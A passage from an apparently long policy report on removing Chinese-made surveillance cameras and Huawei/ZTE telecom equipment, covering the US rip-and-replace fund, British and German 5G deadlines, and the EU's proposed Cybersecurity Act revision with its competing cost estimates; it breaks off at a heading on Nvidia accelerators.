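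Incomplete inventories caused larger errors. Australia's Defence Department first told Paterson that it had one device, and the figure later rose to about 40. After his count appeared, Marles ordered a physical search of the department's property, and staff found 435. *Defence finds 435 Chinese cameras* (Basford Canales, 2023) reports that some were in shops, homes and daycare centres that nobody had searched before. In February the department had removed every *registered* system, about a tenth of the total. It left some cameras up because they were needed for workplace safety or were hard to reach, but promised to remove them all by 30 June. A physical search can find cameras, but it would not help a company find AI models its staff have downloaded.

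British councils may know even less about their cameras. Sampson wrote to 354 of them in 2022, and 143 replied. According to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Initial analysis of the 2022 Local Authority survey*, most did not know whether they were using equipment from companies about which concerns had been raised. For traffic enforcement the figure was 98 per cent. These percentages are probably too high, because the tables combine "do not know" with "no", "not applicable" and missing answers. More convincingly, 17 of the 19 councils with cameras on vehicles did not identify the maker. One council, Carmarthenshire, had decided to buy no more equipment from Hikvision and was considering removing what it had.

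A public body may also know where the cameras are but not control them. In November 2023 the Scottish Government disclosed, in response to a freedom-of-information request, that six of its main buildings had 60 Hikvision cameras. It was already replacing its security systems and promised to remove the Hikvision equipment by January 2024, but only from buildings it controlled, which had 12 of the cameras. The other 48 were in the stairwells, entrances and shared areas of a Glasgow office block controlled by a landlord (Scottish Government, 2024). A tenant can ask the landlord to replace such cameras or add a condition to the next lease.

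Some owners refuse to answer. Ireland's Office of Public Works cited security when it refused to give The Journal and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties the advice it had received about Hikvision. Fort Drum, an American army base that had bought $30,000 worth of Hikvision cameras, declined to comment on them. Security is a reasonable ground for keeping camera locations secret, since a map of them would help a burglar, but a much weaker one for withholding totals or general advice. Australian agencies gave Paterson their totals, and Scotland named the building with the most cameras.

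### Which cameras came down

| Case | What became public | Pressure on owners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive British government sites | Share of affected sites still to finish | Advice in 2022, later a deadline of April 2025 | Half done by April 2024; minister announced completion in November 2025 |
| Police in England and Wales | At least 24 of 39 bodies used flagged equipment | No removal order in the 2022 instruction | Forces asked for guidance |
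| Scottish Government | 60 cameras in six buildings | Its own replacement programme | 12 due for removal by January 2024; 48 outside the promise |
| Australian government | At least 913 devices at 254 sites | Ministerial promise on the day of publication | Departments reportedly decided on removal within eleven days |
| Irish public bodies | More than 700 council cameras, 400 at one hospital | None from national government | Still in use in 2025 |
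| US federal contractors | Declarations to the government | Loss of federal contracts | Extent of removal unclear |

Removal went furthest in Britain's sensitive sites and in Australian departments, where someone with authority over the buildings decided that the cameras must be removed. In Ireland, nobody made such a decision after publication, and the cameras stayed. A formal deadline seems to have mattered less than the decision itself, since Australian departments began without one, but Britain's deadline let Parliament measure progress. Both governments also had a list of affected sites, although Australia's was badly incomplete at first, and someone outside the departments who kept asking about the cameras.

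Six cases are too few to separate these influences, and they are not a random sample. Journalists and campaigners look where they expect to find cameras, and a council that quietly replaces its system may never appear in the news. Australia had also excluded Huawei from its 5G networks five years before Paterson's count. A government that already distrusted Chinese suppliers was more likely to act on the count, which may therefore have mattered less than its timing suggests.

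The low price of cameras also helped. For an entire national government, 913 new cameras would cost about $430,000 at the Idaho air base's price, or about $1.3 million at three times that price. Ministers could promise that on the day the news broke. A rural telephone company facing a $50 million replacement could not have made the same promise, even if it knew exactly what equipment was on its masts.

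## The United States: removal with public money and a deadline

In the Secure Networks Act, which became law on 12 March 2020, Congress used both an obligation and a subsidy to get Huawei and ZTE equipment out of small carriers' networks. The Act required the FCC to list the communications equipment that threatens national security, known as "covered" equipment, and to set up a fund for replacing it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Eighty-six organisations take part in the programme, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Priority 1 Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients* (2026). Most are small carriers, but they also include a university and some school districts that run qualifying networks.

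### How a carrier gets its money

The fund covers carriers with up to ten million customers. It pays for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment that they obtained on or before 30 June 2020, so nobody could buy cheap Huawei equipment after that date and charge the government for removing it. Carriers could apply from 29 October 2021 to 28 January 2022.

Each applicant estimated what removal, replacement and disposal would cost. It could use standard prices from an FCC catalogue, or submit its own figures with supporting documents and certify that it had made them in good faith. The FCC approved the applications in July 2022. A carrier then had a year to obtain its first payment and a year from that payment to finish the work.

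Approval caps what a carrier can receive. To be paid, the carrier submits invoices to the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which administers the fund. The firm checks whether each cost is normal for a change of supplier, what the alternatives would have cost, and how the new equipment's functions compare with the old equipment's. By 29 May 2026 carriers had filed 57,743 claims, and the FCC judged less than 0.1% of the money paid out to be improper.

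The last steps have their own deadlines, which the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) sets out.

| Step | Date for carriers without an extension |
|---|---|
| Finish removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment | 8 May 2026 |
| Certify that the work is complete | 18 May 2026 |
| Submit the last claims | 5 September 2026 |
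| Account for all the money spent | 4 November 2026 |
| Admit an inspector, who confirms that the old equipment no longer exists | At least once, on written notice |
| Close the project | After a check of payment records |

A carrier must keep its records for ten years after the final payment. If it doesn't correct a violation, it has to repay the money and can also lose other federal telecom subsidies. So far the penalties have been mild. In May 2026, three weeks after giving Stealth Communications six more months to finish, the FCC proposed fining the company $14,000 for refusing inspectors access to two of its premises.

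The certificate covers only the equipment in a carrier's network when it applied, and the fund covers only two suppliers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*, reported that Chinese telecom companies had kept footholds in American networks despite the federal crackdown. Those footholds could remain even if every carrier in the programme finished its project.

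### The years of partial funding

Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December 2020, before any carrier had applied. Carriers then asked for more than $5.5 billion, according to Next TV's *‘Rip and Replace’ Shortfall Could Be Dire for Rural Broadband*, and the FCC accepted $4.98 billion of that as reasonable. The law gave priority to carriers with two million customers or fewer. Even they had asked for far more than the fund held, so in 2022 each received 39.5 per cent of its approved costs but still had to remove all the equipment.

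SI Wireless, a small carrier in Tennessee and Kentucky, told the FCC that it had run on Huawei equipment since 2011 and had about 30,000 subscribers at its peak (SI Wireless, 2025). It put the cost of replacing the whole network at $181 million.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the whole project | $181 million |
| First allocation, at 39.5 per cent | $71.5 million |
| Shortfall | $109.5 million |

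The network had 204 cell sites, so the project cost an average of about $887,000 per site, including central equipment. The first allocation would have paid for about 80 sites. A carrier in that position could replace 80 sites and leave Huawei equipment running on the other 124, but it would have to operate two systems and would still break the law at the deadline. Or it could take down all 204 and leave most of its customers without service. It could also do very little and hope that Congress would provide the rest.

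The third choice often made sense for the carrier, because the old network still worked and brought in revenue. RCR Wireless News' *CCA, seven other orgs call for full rip-and-replace funding* reports that eight trade associations told Congress that untrusted equipment remained in service for lack of money, "including some near military bases, airports and other areas of strategic importance". The associations were lobbying for their members, but the FCC also described the shortfall as a serious obstacle. Its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, was still writing to Congress about it in May 2024.

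SI Wireless first dismantled all 204 sites and two central switches, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Small Carriers Suing for $430 Million in Rip and Replace Money* (2025). Rebuilding was much slower. Telecompetitor's *SI Wireless Again Scolds FCC for Lack of Rip-and-Replace Reimbursement* covers a later filing in which the company reported new equipment on more than 90 towers, with under 15 per cent of them, or about a dozen, online. The others still had to be connected to the rest of the network, adjusted and tested, and SI Wireless said it could not afford the staff.

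SI Wireless also complained that the money arrived slowly. By April 2023 many of its contractors had waited more than 200 days for payment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SI Wireless Complains of Rip and Replace Payment Delay*. DatacenterDynamics' *SI Wireless fears for future amid slow progress of rip and replace* reports that after two years the company had received just over $24 million, about a third of its first allocation and 13 per cent of the full cost. The 4G equipment it needed was also scarce, because manufacturers were moving to 5G and had cut production, and the company said the fund would not pay for 5G (Inside Towers' *SI Wireless Rips 'Rip & Replace'*).

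In July 2024 the FCC froze SI Wireless's payments and asked whether the company provided a service to customers, as the law requires. SI Wireless traces this to a remark by one of its owners, Leslie Williams, who had told The Washington Post that customers were "without service". The company argues that it could hardly serve customers on a network it was replacing, and it accuses the authorities of retaliation. But the FCC had some reason to ask, because Williams also had a stake in PTA-FLA. The FCC had turned down that company's request for money from the fund because it had provided no wireless service of its own since 2014.

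SI Wireless sued in June 2025 for more than $156 million. *Claims Court Tosses Wireless Co.'s 'Rip And Replace' Suit* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 because the company had brought it in the wrong court. The ruling did not decide whether the government owes the money. The freeze makes SI Wireless an extreme case, since most carriers could at least draw their 39.5 per cent. The project is also expensive for its size. It would cost about $16,000 for each of the 11,000 customers the company claimed in 2025, more than three times what Nemont estimated in Montana.

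### What followed full funding

On 23 December 2024 a new law allowed the FCC to borrow $3.08 billion from the Treasury, exactly enough to close the funding gap. The FCC borrowed the money in March 2025, and in April it raised every active small carrier's allocation to 100 per cent of its original approved estimate. It made the first payments on 8 May, which started a new one-year term for finishing the work. The FCC has since repaid the loan, thanks partly to an auction of radio frequencies in June 2026, according to RBR's *FCC Repays Big Treasury Loan Following Auction Success*.

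The FCC reports to Congress about every six months. Its last three reports give these figures for the small carriers' 126 projects. Each percentage is the share of carriers that reported that problem.

| | June 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects certified complete | 34 | 13 | 53 |
| Lack of money | 42% | No longer cited | Not listed |
| Late or scarce equipment | 39% | 17% | 35% |
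| Shortage of workers | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 17% | 4% | 15% |
| Permits and access to sites | Not listed | Not listed | 11% |

Completion of rip and replace projects doubled from 21 per cent in December to 42 per cent in June, according to an FCC estimate that includes carriers which say they have finished but have not yet filed the certificate. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares the 53 completed projects with the 13 of six months earlier, which makes completions appear to have quadrupled. The number had fallen from 34 to 13 only because the FCC changed what it counted. Carriers that had certified before the new money arrived could use it for further work, and then had to certify again.

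Even 42 per cent understates how much Huawei and ZTE equipment is gone, because a project counts as complete only when the replacement works and the carrier has disposed of the old equipment. Two carriers with unfinished projects had already achieved the main national security aim of removing the equipment. Nemont had removed and disposed of all its Huawei equipment by early 2026, but it needed more time because cables took four months to arrive and a truckload of new equipment had arrived damaged. Southern Ohio Communication Services had removed and replaced everything and was waiting for a disposal company to quote a price.

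### The extensions

The law lets the FCC give a carrier up to six more months at a time if the delay is not the carrier's fault. On 1 May 2026, a week before the deadline, the FCC gave extra time to 27 participants with 65 unfinished projects between them. Viaero Wireless had 22 of those projects. Most of the new deadlines fell on 8 November 2026.

The carriers' reasons were often very practical:

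- Union Telephone had 115 sites on federal, tribal and other public land. Permits typically took 15 months, and one took 51.
- Copper Valley Wireless flew equipment to some Alaskan towers by helicopter and had to wait for good weather.
- Hotwire Communications had to enter customers' homes to replace their equipment, and some customers did not answer its messages or the door.
- Pine Belt Cellular could not work on one tower until the owner was allowed to remove a migratory bird's nest.
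- Gogo, which provides internet access on aircraft, could not run its old and new networks at the same time, and was waiting for software to complete the new one.

The boom in AI data centres also slowed the work. Viaero was competing with data centres for power distribution units, which every site needs, and WorldCell Solutions blamed delays on the worldwide shortage of memory chips. One late component can hold up a whole site, because crews cannot start until every part has arrived.

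In March 2026 the FCC refused two requests for more time. Waxahachie, a Texas school district, had sent a single sentence about memory shortages and higher prices, and WorldCell had cited only "unexpected challenges". Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026) described the decisions as a tougher stance. But WorldCell applied again with more detail, and the FCC gave it until 31 August, the date it had originally requested. The refusals made carriers document their delays better.

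The FCC wrote in May that it expected no further extensions. In June it gave four more carriers extra time, and in September it gave four carriers a second extension. The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) gives Velocity Communications until February 2027 and NfinityLink until March. NfinityLink had received incompatible core equipment and defective power supplies, and then suffered a ransomware attack. Viaero had promised to remove all its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026, nearly two months after its extended deadline.

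Most of the extensions have now expired. The FCC's next report to Congress, due in mid-December 2026, should contain the first full count since they expired.

### Money or deadline?

The payment of 8 May 2025 started the one-year period for removal. No group of carriers received full funding or a new deadline without the other, so the completion figures cannot show how much each contributed.

From 2022 carriers had a legal deadline and 39.5 per cent of the money, and many deadlines slipped. This suggests that a deadline alone would not have been enough for most carriers. Yet 34 projects were certified by June 2025, only weeks after carriers began receiving the new money, so partial funding must have been enough for some, perhaps those with small projects or other sources of cash.

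The best evidence that money mattered is that 42 per cent of carriers named lack of funding as an obstacle before full funding, and none did afterwards. Carriers had a motive to blame the shortfall while they wanted Congress to cover it, but the figures for SI Wireless's 204 sites suggest that the complaint was real.

After full funding, approved claims rose by a smaller amount in each half-year. The FCC had approved $944 million in claims by December 2024, nearly $1.15 billion by the end of May 2025, $1.34 billion by the end of November and $1.49 billion by late May 2026. The increases were about $206 million, $185 million and $158 million. Claims can follow the work by months, so these figures may not include a late rush before the deadline. The total in May 2026 was still below the $1.9 billion that Congress had provided in 2020.

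The extra $3.08 billion may still have been necessary, because each carrier had its own ceiling, and one that had used up its share could not draw on money meant for another. A carrier also needs to know that it can pay for the whole network before it starts ordering equipment, so the promise of money may have mattered more than the cash paid out so far. However, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Eltopia Communications said late reimbursement was holding up a shipment of Ericsson equipment.

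The deadline probably affected when carriers finished, since so many certified around May 2026. But the certificate was due ten days after the deadline, and 23 carriers that hadn't filed one had already told the FCC by late 2025 that they were finished. Some of the certificates filed in the spring were therefore for work done earlier.

The reasons carriers gave for delay are also hard to interpret. The June 2026 percentages come from 80 status updates, and carriers that had finished no longer had to file. Those still filing probably had harder projects, so the share reporting a problem could rise even if no carrier's position got worse. Carriers also had a reason to report late deliveries and bad weather but not poor planning, because they could win an extension only by showing that the delay was outside their control.

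Public money seems to have made removal possible for most small carriers, while the deadline made them set dates and explain every delay. Neither solved the shortage of workers qualified to climb towers. Country Wireless, in northern Wisconsin, lost its certified crew and had to wait until September for another.

Level 3 Communications, the only large company in the programme, may provide a better test. The FCC refused it money in 2022 but later gave it what was left of the loan, enough for 29.79 per cent of its approved costs. Its year to remove the equipment began with its first payment on 27 May 2026. If it finishes by May 2027, it will have shown that a large company can manage with less than a third of the cost covered, but not that a small one could.

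### Drones: grounding the old or blocking the new

In 2023, Florida stopped public agencies from using Chinese-made drones and gave them far less money for replacements than the fleet was worth. The shortfall did not have the same effect as it had on the carriers, because an agency can comply by leaving its drones in their cases, and nobody loses telephone service. But the agency may then have to search for a missing person without a drone. Florida could therefore end the use of flagged drones without paying to replace them all, but most of the loss fell on the agencies and the people who relied on them.

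In December 2025, the FCC stopped approving new foreign-made drone models but let owners keep flying and updating the ones they had. Devices that use radio generally need FCC approval before anyone can import or sell them, so this kept the new models off the US market.

In 2026 the FCC extended the same approach to older Huawei and ZTE models (Li 2026, *US widens China tech ban to include legacy Huawei, ZTE equipment*). It then announced plans to cover components as well as whole products (Law360, *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*). In September, members of Congress Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone introduced a bill to increase oversight of the list of covered equipment (Neenan 2026, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*).

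None of these bans makes an owner remove anything, so the government does not have to pay for replacements. How quickly they reduce the risk depends on how long the equipment lasts. Suppose drones last four years and base stations ten, and owners replace them at a steady rate. Two years after a ban on new purchases, half the flagged drones would be gone but only a fifth of the base stations. Blocking new models may therefore be enough for drones, if a few more years of risk are acceptable. For a mobile network, it would leave most of the equipment in place for years, which is why Congress ended up paying to remove it.

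## Europe: orders and deadlines without public money

European governments have mostly expected telephone companies to pay for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. They have given the companies time, so that more of the equipment can reach the end of its useful life before it has to be removed. In June 2026 a US official suggested that NATO allies use their defence budgets for the work, but the idea got little support, according to *US urges NATO allies to use defence funds to replace Huawei* (Stan, 2026). The arguments in Europe have therefore been about how long the companies get and which parts of their networks they must change.

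### Britain: from a cap to a removal order

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could stay in 5G networks under the NCSC's conditions, including the 35 per cent cap. Operators had three years to get below the cap, and BT expected this to cost it £500 million over five years. In March, 38 Conservative MPs voted against the government for an amendment to exclude high-risk suppliers completely by the end of 2022. The government defeated the amendment by 24 votes.

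Britain changed its policy after the American sanctions of 15 May on Huawei's chip supply. Huawei would have to build its future products with unfamiliar chips, so Britain could no longer count on a steady supply of equipment that its inspectors understood. Nobody had found a backdoor since January, and the equipment already on the masts had not changed. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, then the culture secretary, told Parliament that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment at the end of the year and remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

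Ministers were also under pressure from Washington and from their own party, and the sanctions gave them a technical reason to do what both wanted. The supply problem justifies the purchase ban better than the removal order, since the NCSC's plan still covered equipment already in use. That weakness mattered less because the deadline was long, and much of the equipment would need replacing by 2027 anyway.

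Five days before the announcement, executives from BT and Vodafone told a parliamentary committee that removing Huawei within three years would cut off customers' service. BT's Howard Watson asked for at least five years and preferably seven. The government gave operators almost seven and a half, and BT then said it could comply within the £500 million it had already announced. Dowden estimated that the government's decisions on Huawei that year would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

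The decision became legally binding only on 13 October 2022, when the government used a 2021 law to send a formal direction to 35 telecom companies. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to 10 per cent of its turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach. The direction postponed two earlier deadlines but kept the final one.

| Requirement | Original deadline | Deadline in the 2022 direction |
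|---|---|---|
| Reduce Huawei to 35 per cent of the 5G radio access network | 28 January 2023 | 31 July 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from the core | 28 January 2023 | 31 December 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from 5G networks entirely | End of 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

BT missed part of the core deadline, despite the extra eleven months. It had moved almost all its core traffic off Huawei equipment by the end of 2023, but some older 2G and 3G services still depended on that equipment. Progress on the masts is harder to follow than in the United States, where the FCC regularly publishes a count of finished projects. In 2021 Vodafone chose Samsung as a main supplier for about 2,500 masts that it planned to convert by 2027. Operators now have just under thirteen months left, and judging by the American programme, the last sites will probably be the slowest.

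### Germany: what the contracts leave in place

The German government first wanted Huawei completely out of mobile networks by 2026, according to heise online's *German 5G networks*. Operators warned of higher costs and worse service, and there was talk of claims for damages. Reuters' *Germany weighs curbs on Huawei* describes a more gradual plan, under which operators would remove Chinese components from the core network by 2026 and reduce their share elsewhere. The operators threatened legal action over that plan too.

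In July 2024 the two sides settled. The interior ministry (BMI 2024) announced that the core networks would contain no Huawei or ZTE components by the end of 2026, and that operators would replace the two companies' critical management systems in the access and transport networks by the end of 2029. The operators signed public-law contracts, binding agreements between a public authority and a company. Because they had agreed to the terms, they were less likely to sue.

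The first deadline is 31 December 2026, and the operators should be able to meet it. According to heise online's *5G networks*, Huawei technology already played hardly any role in the core networks of Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica when they signed the contracts. Ericsson has since announced a comprehensive modernisation of Telefónica's German core. It will be clear only after the deadline whether all three companies have complied, but if they have, that will mostly confirm a change that was well under way before they signed.

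Germany's compromise sets a 2029 deadline for replacing the software that controls the antennas and base stations, but lets the hardware stay. Replacing the software would reduce Huawei's control over the network by removing one way to send commands to thousands of masts at once. Huawei base stations would still run code written by Huawei, though, and would still need updates.

It also depends on Huawei's help, as Britain's controls did. Another company's software can manage Huawei's antennas only if Huawei opens its proprietary system, according to heise online.

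In November 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Germany's Federal Network Agency was considering classing 5G base stations as particularly sensitive components for the first time. Semlali (2026), in *L’Allemagne envisage d’élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*, relays the report and notes that other makers' parts do not always work with Huawei's and ZTE's integrated systems. A ban on Chinese base stations could therefore remove both companies from the German market. Operators that planned around the 2024 contracts would then have to replace the hardware those contracts let them keep.

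Spain has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026) describes Spain and Germany as the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese technology suppliers.

### From a voluntary toolbox to a proposed law

On 29 January 2020, the day after Britain announced its cap, the EU published the 5G toolbox, a set of measures its member states had agreed to recommend. It advised governments to assess the risk from each supplier and keep high-risk suppliers out of the key parts of their networks. Each government could decide whether to do so.

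By June 2023, 24 of the 27 member states had passed or were preparing laws that let them restrict suppliers, but only ten had used such powers, according to a Commission progress report. BISI's *EU’s Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology* describes how Sweden, one of those that acted, used binding measures to keep certain suppliers out of its 5G networks. Elsewhere the advice had less effect. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) cites research that found high-risk suppliers had a share above 40 per cent in the 5G radio networks of eleven member states. A more recent estimate puts the average share at about 32 per cent.

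On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would set general rules for the supply of digital equipment to critical industries. It preferred this to issuing more voluntary toolboxes or making only the 5G one compulsory. The draft would require high-risk suppliers to be phased out of listed key assets in 5G networks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026).

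VinciWorks' *Cybersecurity Act 2 and the Digital Networks Act* explains that the 36-month limit for mobile networks would start when the EU published a list of high-risk suppliers, whereas GSMA Intelligence counts it from the law's adoption. On VinciWorks' reading, operators would gain a month for every month the EU spent drawing up the list. During the 36 months, they could not install new components from a listed supplier. The Commission would set the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later.

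The draft also rules out the alternative that Austria's Magenta asked for, which was to rely on security certification instead of excluding suppliers by origin. The European Commission explains that testing bodies could not certify 5G products from high-risk suppliers, so a product that passed every technical test would still be refused because of who made it.

### Opening the two cost estimates

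The Commission estimates that the change would cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, or about €10 billion to €13 billion in all. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' trade body GSMA, puts the cost for telecom networks at €30 billion to €40 billion. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) attributes much of the gap to the Commission counting only mobile networks. That difference explains about two-thirds of the gap, and most of the rest appears to come from how the two estimates treat equipment that operators would have replaced anyway.

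The Commission worked from the top down:

1. It started with what operators had invested in 5G radio and core equipment in the EU since 2019.
2. It assumed that 32 to 40 per cent of this equipment came from high-risk suppliers.
3. It assumed that operators normally replace 10 to 15 per cent of their equipment each year, which comes to 30 to 45 per cent over three years.
4. It left out the cost of this normal modernisation and spread the remaining cost over the three years.

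The top of its cost range is 26 per cent above the bottom, and 40 is 25 per cent above 32, so the uncertainty about Huawei's and ZTE's share of the equipment seems to account for nearly the whole range. The true cost also depends on how old the equipment is.

GSMA Intelligence started with cost estimates from the seven operator groups that sponsored its study, each covering the replacement of equipment in the group's own mobile, fixed and transport networks. These groups have 258 million of the EU's 588 million mobile connections, so GSMA Intelligence had to estimate the cost for the other operators. For the higher total, it assumed that they would all pay the same average amount per connection as the sponsors. For the lower total, it assigned no cost to operators whose recent mobile networks had no recorded high-risk supplier, the full average to those with at least one, and a figure in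 between to those without supplier records.

Both methods are crude because they count a company with a handful of Huawei base stations the same as one with thousands. The higher total also seems too high, because the sponsors are more likely than other operators to have high-risk equipment. In the past ten years, 71 per cent of the sponsors had launched a network with some, against 51 per cent of the others. Readers cannot reproduce the lower total exactly, because the appendix divides 409 million mobile connections among its three groups of other operators, although only 330 million are outside the survey.

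The more important problem is that the study's list of what it includes and excludes mentions no deduction for equipment due for replacement. The table starts from the midpoint of the Commission's estimate and ends at GSMA Intelligence's central estimate. It assumes that the Commission deducted 37.5 per cent, the middle of its range, for normal replacement.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commission's estimate for 5G, over three years | €11.6 billion |
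| Add the equipment operators would have replaced anyway | €6.9 billion |
| Add the remaining difference for mobile networks | €0.5 billion |
| Add fixed networks | €5 billion |
| Add transport networks | €11 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence's central estimate | €35 billion |

The two sides therefore hardly disagree about the price of replacing the mobile equipment. The close match is probably partly a coincidence, because GSMA Intelligence includes some management systems and service platforms that the Commission may have left out, and the Commission does not say exactly how much it deducted. But asset life alone is enough to explain most of the difference for mobile networks.

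Neither total is a good measure of what the law would cost. The Commission's is incomplete because the draft also covers fixed and transport equipment, and GSMA Intelligence rightly complains that the Commission published no estimate for fixed networks. But GSMA Intelligence's own total overstates the *extra* cost. It also assumes operators would have to replace everything soon, although fixed networks may get a later deadline.

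The Commission's normal replacement rate can also be used to estimate how much a longer deadline would save. Suppose operators stop buying from high-risk suppliers today and replace 12.5 per cent of the flagged mobile equipment each year, and that replacing all of it would cost them €19 billion.

| Time allowed | Replaced anyway | Price of equipment replaced early |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 37.5% | €11.9 billion |
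| 5 years | 62.5% | €7.1 billion |
| 7 years | 87.5% | €2.4 billion |

This is one reason Britain's seven-year order provoked less resistance than the EU's three-year one. Strand Consult, which favours removal, argues that European operators would have almost five years, because the law would take 12 to 18 months to pass. That is fair for operators that change their purchases now, but those that wait for the final text will have only three years and a larger bill.

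Even the €11.9 billion overstates the economic loss, because operators would have spent most of it later anyway. Replacing the equipment at the three-year deadline would mean buying it about two and a half years early on average. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, that would cost operators about 16 per cent of the price, or €1.9 billion. Counting later replacement cycles would more than double this. Operators must still find the full €11.9 billion in cash, which is why their lobbying mostly uses the larger number.

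Operators would also face higher prices because fewer suppliers would compete. GSMA Intelligence expects this to add €8.5 billion to the cost of their planned purchases from 2027 to 2030. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) lists up to €2 billion a year of new investment in trusted suppliers as an effect of the law. That money would benefit companies such as Ericsson and Nokia but would not reduce the operators' bills.

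The Commission also mistakenly understates the cost of its proposal in one place, putting it at most at €6.50 to €8.30 per mobile subscriber over three years. Those figures must be per year, because they equal the proposal's annual cost divided by the EU's 520 million subscribers, and the Commission lists them as annual in one of its own tables. The three-year total is about €20 to €25 per subscriber, compared with GSMA Intelligence's €30 to €42 per connection.

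KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU produced a much larger estimate, that the law would cost the EU €367.8 billion over five years, as Xu reported in *EU cyber plan barring Chinese suppliers will cost US$430 billion*. This total covers many industries besides telecoms and includes wider economic damage as well as new equipment. The telecom part is €57.4 billion, according to GSMA Intelligence. In September, China's foreign ministry cited a total of more than €360 billion when it called the EU's approach "harmful to others and costly to itself", Global Times reported.

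All of these numbers come from interested parties or rely on their data. Even the Commission took some of its market-share figures from Strand Consult. The European Parliament's researchers found that the Commission had made a strong case for reform but left gaps in its analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*.

### How governments softened the proposal

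GSMA, speaking for Europe's mobile operators, called the Commission's timelines unrealistic and pointed out that national security remains each member state's responsibility. In September 2026 the governments proposed the more flexible deadlines that operators wanted.

Such flexibility is reasonable where a rural network has no practical substitute for Huawei, but it could reward operators that ignored the toolbox. A company that kept buying Huawei equipment after 2020 now has a newer network and more to replace, so it has a stronger claim to extra time than a competitor that switched.

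The governments' other change was to a provision that most people assumed was aimed at China. The Commission's draft named no country, but it would have let the EU formally designate one as a cybersecurity risk, then treat suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk and exclude them from essential infrastructure.

China objected early, asking the EU at the World Trade Organization in June to delete or substantially change the provisions on risky countries, high-risk suppliers and non-technical risks, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). In November it voiced "serious concern" about equipment bans in some EU countries (Beijing Review, *China voices serious concern over certain EU countries' ban on Chinese equipment*, 2026).

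By the end of November the governments had dropped the power to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Politico report that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the decision, but Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called it problematic and suggested that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.

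The governments' fear of retaliation had a precedent. Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020, and the following July Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, told investors to expect a much smaller share of the Chinese market as a result. Ericsson had opposed the ban even though it stood to gain customers from Huawei's exclusion. Retaliation can therefore hurt companies that have no untrusted equipment to remove. These losses add to C, the cost of removal in the break-even inequality, but neither the Commission's estimate nor GSMA Intelligence's includes them.

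China got only part of what it asked for. The EU would keep the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, and Huawei would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also reports. Australia's 2018 decision also kept Huawei out without naming a country, but it left carriers to judge which suppliers it covered, whereas the EU would have to publish a list.

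Listing companies one by one takes more work. The European Commission already expected to need extra staff to study who owns each supplier and list its subsidiaries. Without a country designation, officials may also have to build a separate case against each new supplier. China could still retaliate when Huawei appears on the list, so the governments may only have postponed the confrontation. The European Parliament must also agree to the final text before the change becomes law.

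### Guidance, contracts and orders

| Measure | Force | Effect on base stations | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU toolbox, 2020 | Voluntary | Each government decides | Uneven: ten governments had imposed restrictions by mid-2023 |
| German contracts, 2024 | Binding on the operators that signed | Hardware may stay; management software must change by the end of 2029 | Core almost free of Huawei before the contracts began |
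| British direction, 2022 | Binding order with fines | All Huawei 5G equipment must go by the end of 2027 | BT finished most of its core on time; work on masts continues |
| EU proposal, 2026 | Binding if adopted | Removal within 36 months, or longer under the governments' changes | Still under negotiation |

Voluntary guidance mainly helped governments that already wanted to act. It gave them a common method and made their decisions somewhat easier to defend politically, but governments that wanted to avoid the cost were free to ignore it. The share of high-risk equipment in Europe's radio networks fell after 2020, though national bans and ordinary upgrades may explain much of the decline.

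Germany and its operators agreed on the contracts quickly because the terms required little expensive work. The operators had almost finished replacing equipment in the core, and they kept the base stations, which account for most of the cost of replacement. The contracts gave the government a commitment it could enforce, which the toolbox did not, but they also made it harder for the government to ask for more two years later.

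Britain's order is the only one of the three that requires operators to remove the base stations. But British operators also had a long deadline and a supplier whose future products had become uncertain, so many would have had reason to leave Huawei even without an order. German operators signed four years after the sanctions, when Huawei had shown that it could keep supplying equipment. A binding order on this scale, with only three years to comply and no public money, is still untested in Europe.

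## AI accelerators: suspicion on both sides

Chinese companies train and run many of their AI models on accelerators from Nvidia, an American company. Chinese officials worry that Washington could use those chips to track or disable Chinese data centres. They reason much as American and Australian officials did about Huawei, and they face the same difficulty, which is that their companies badly want the equipment.

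### The H20 and the alleged backdoor

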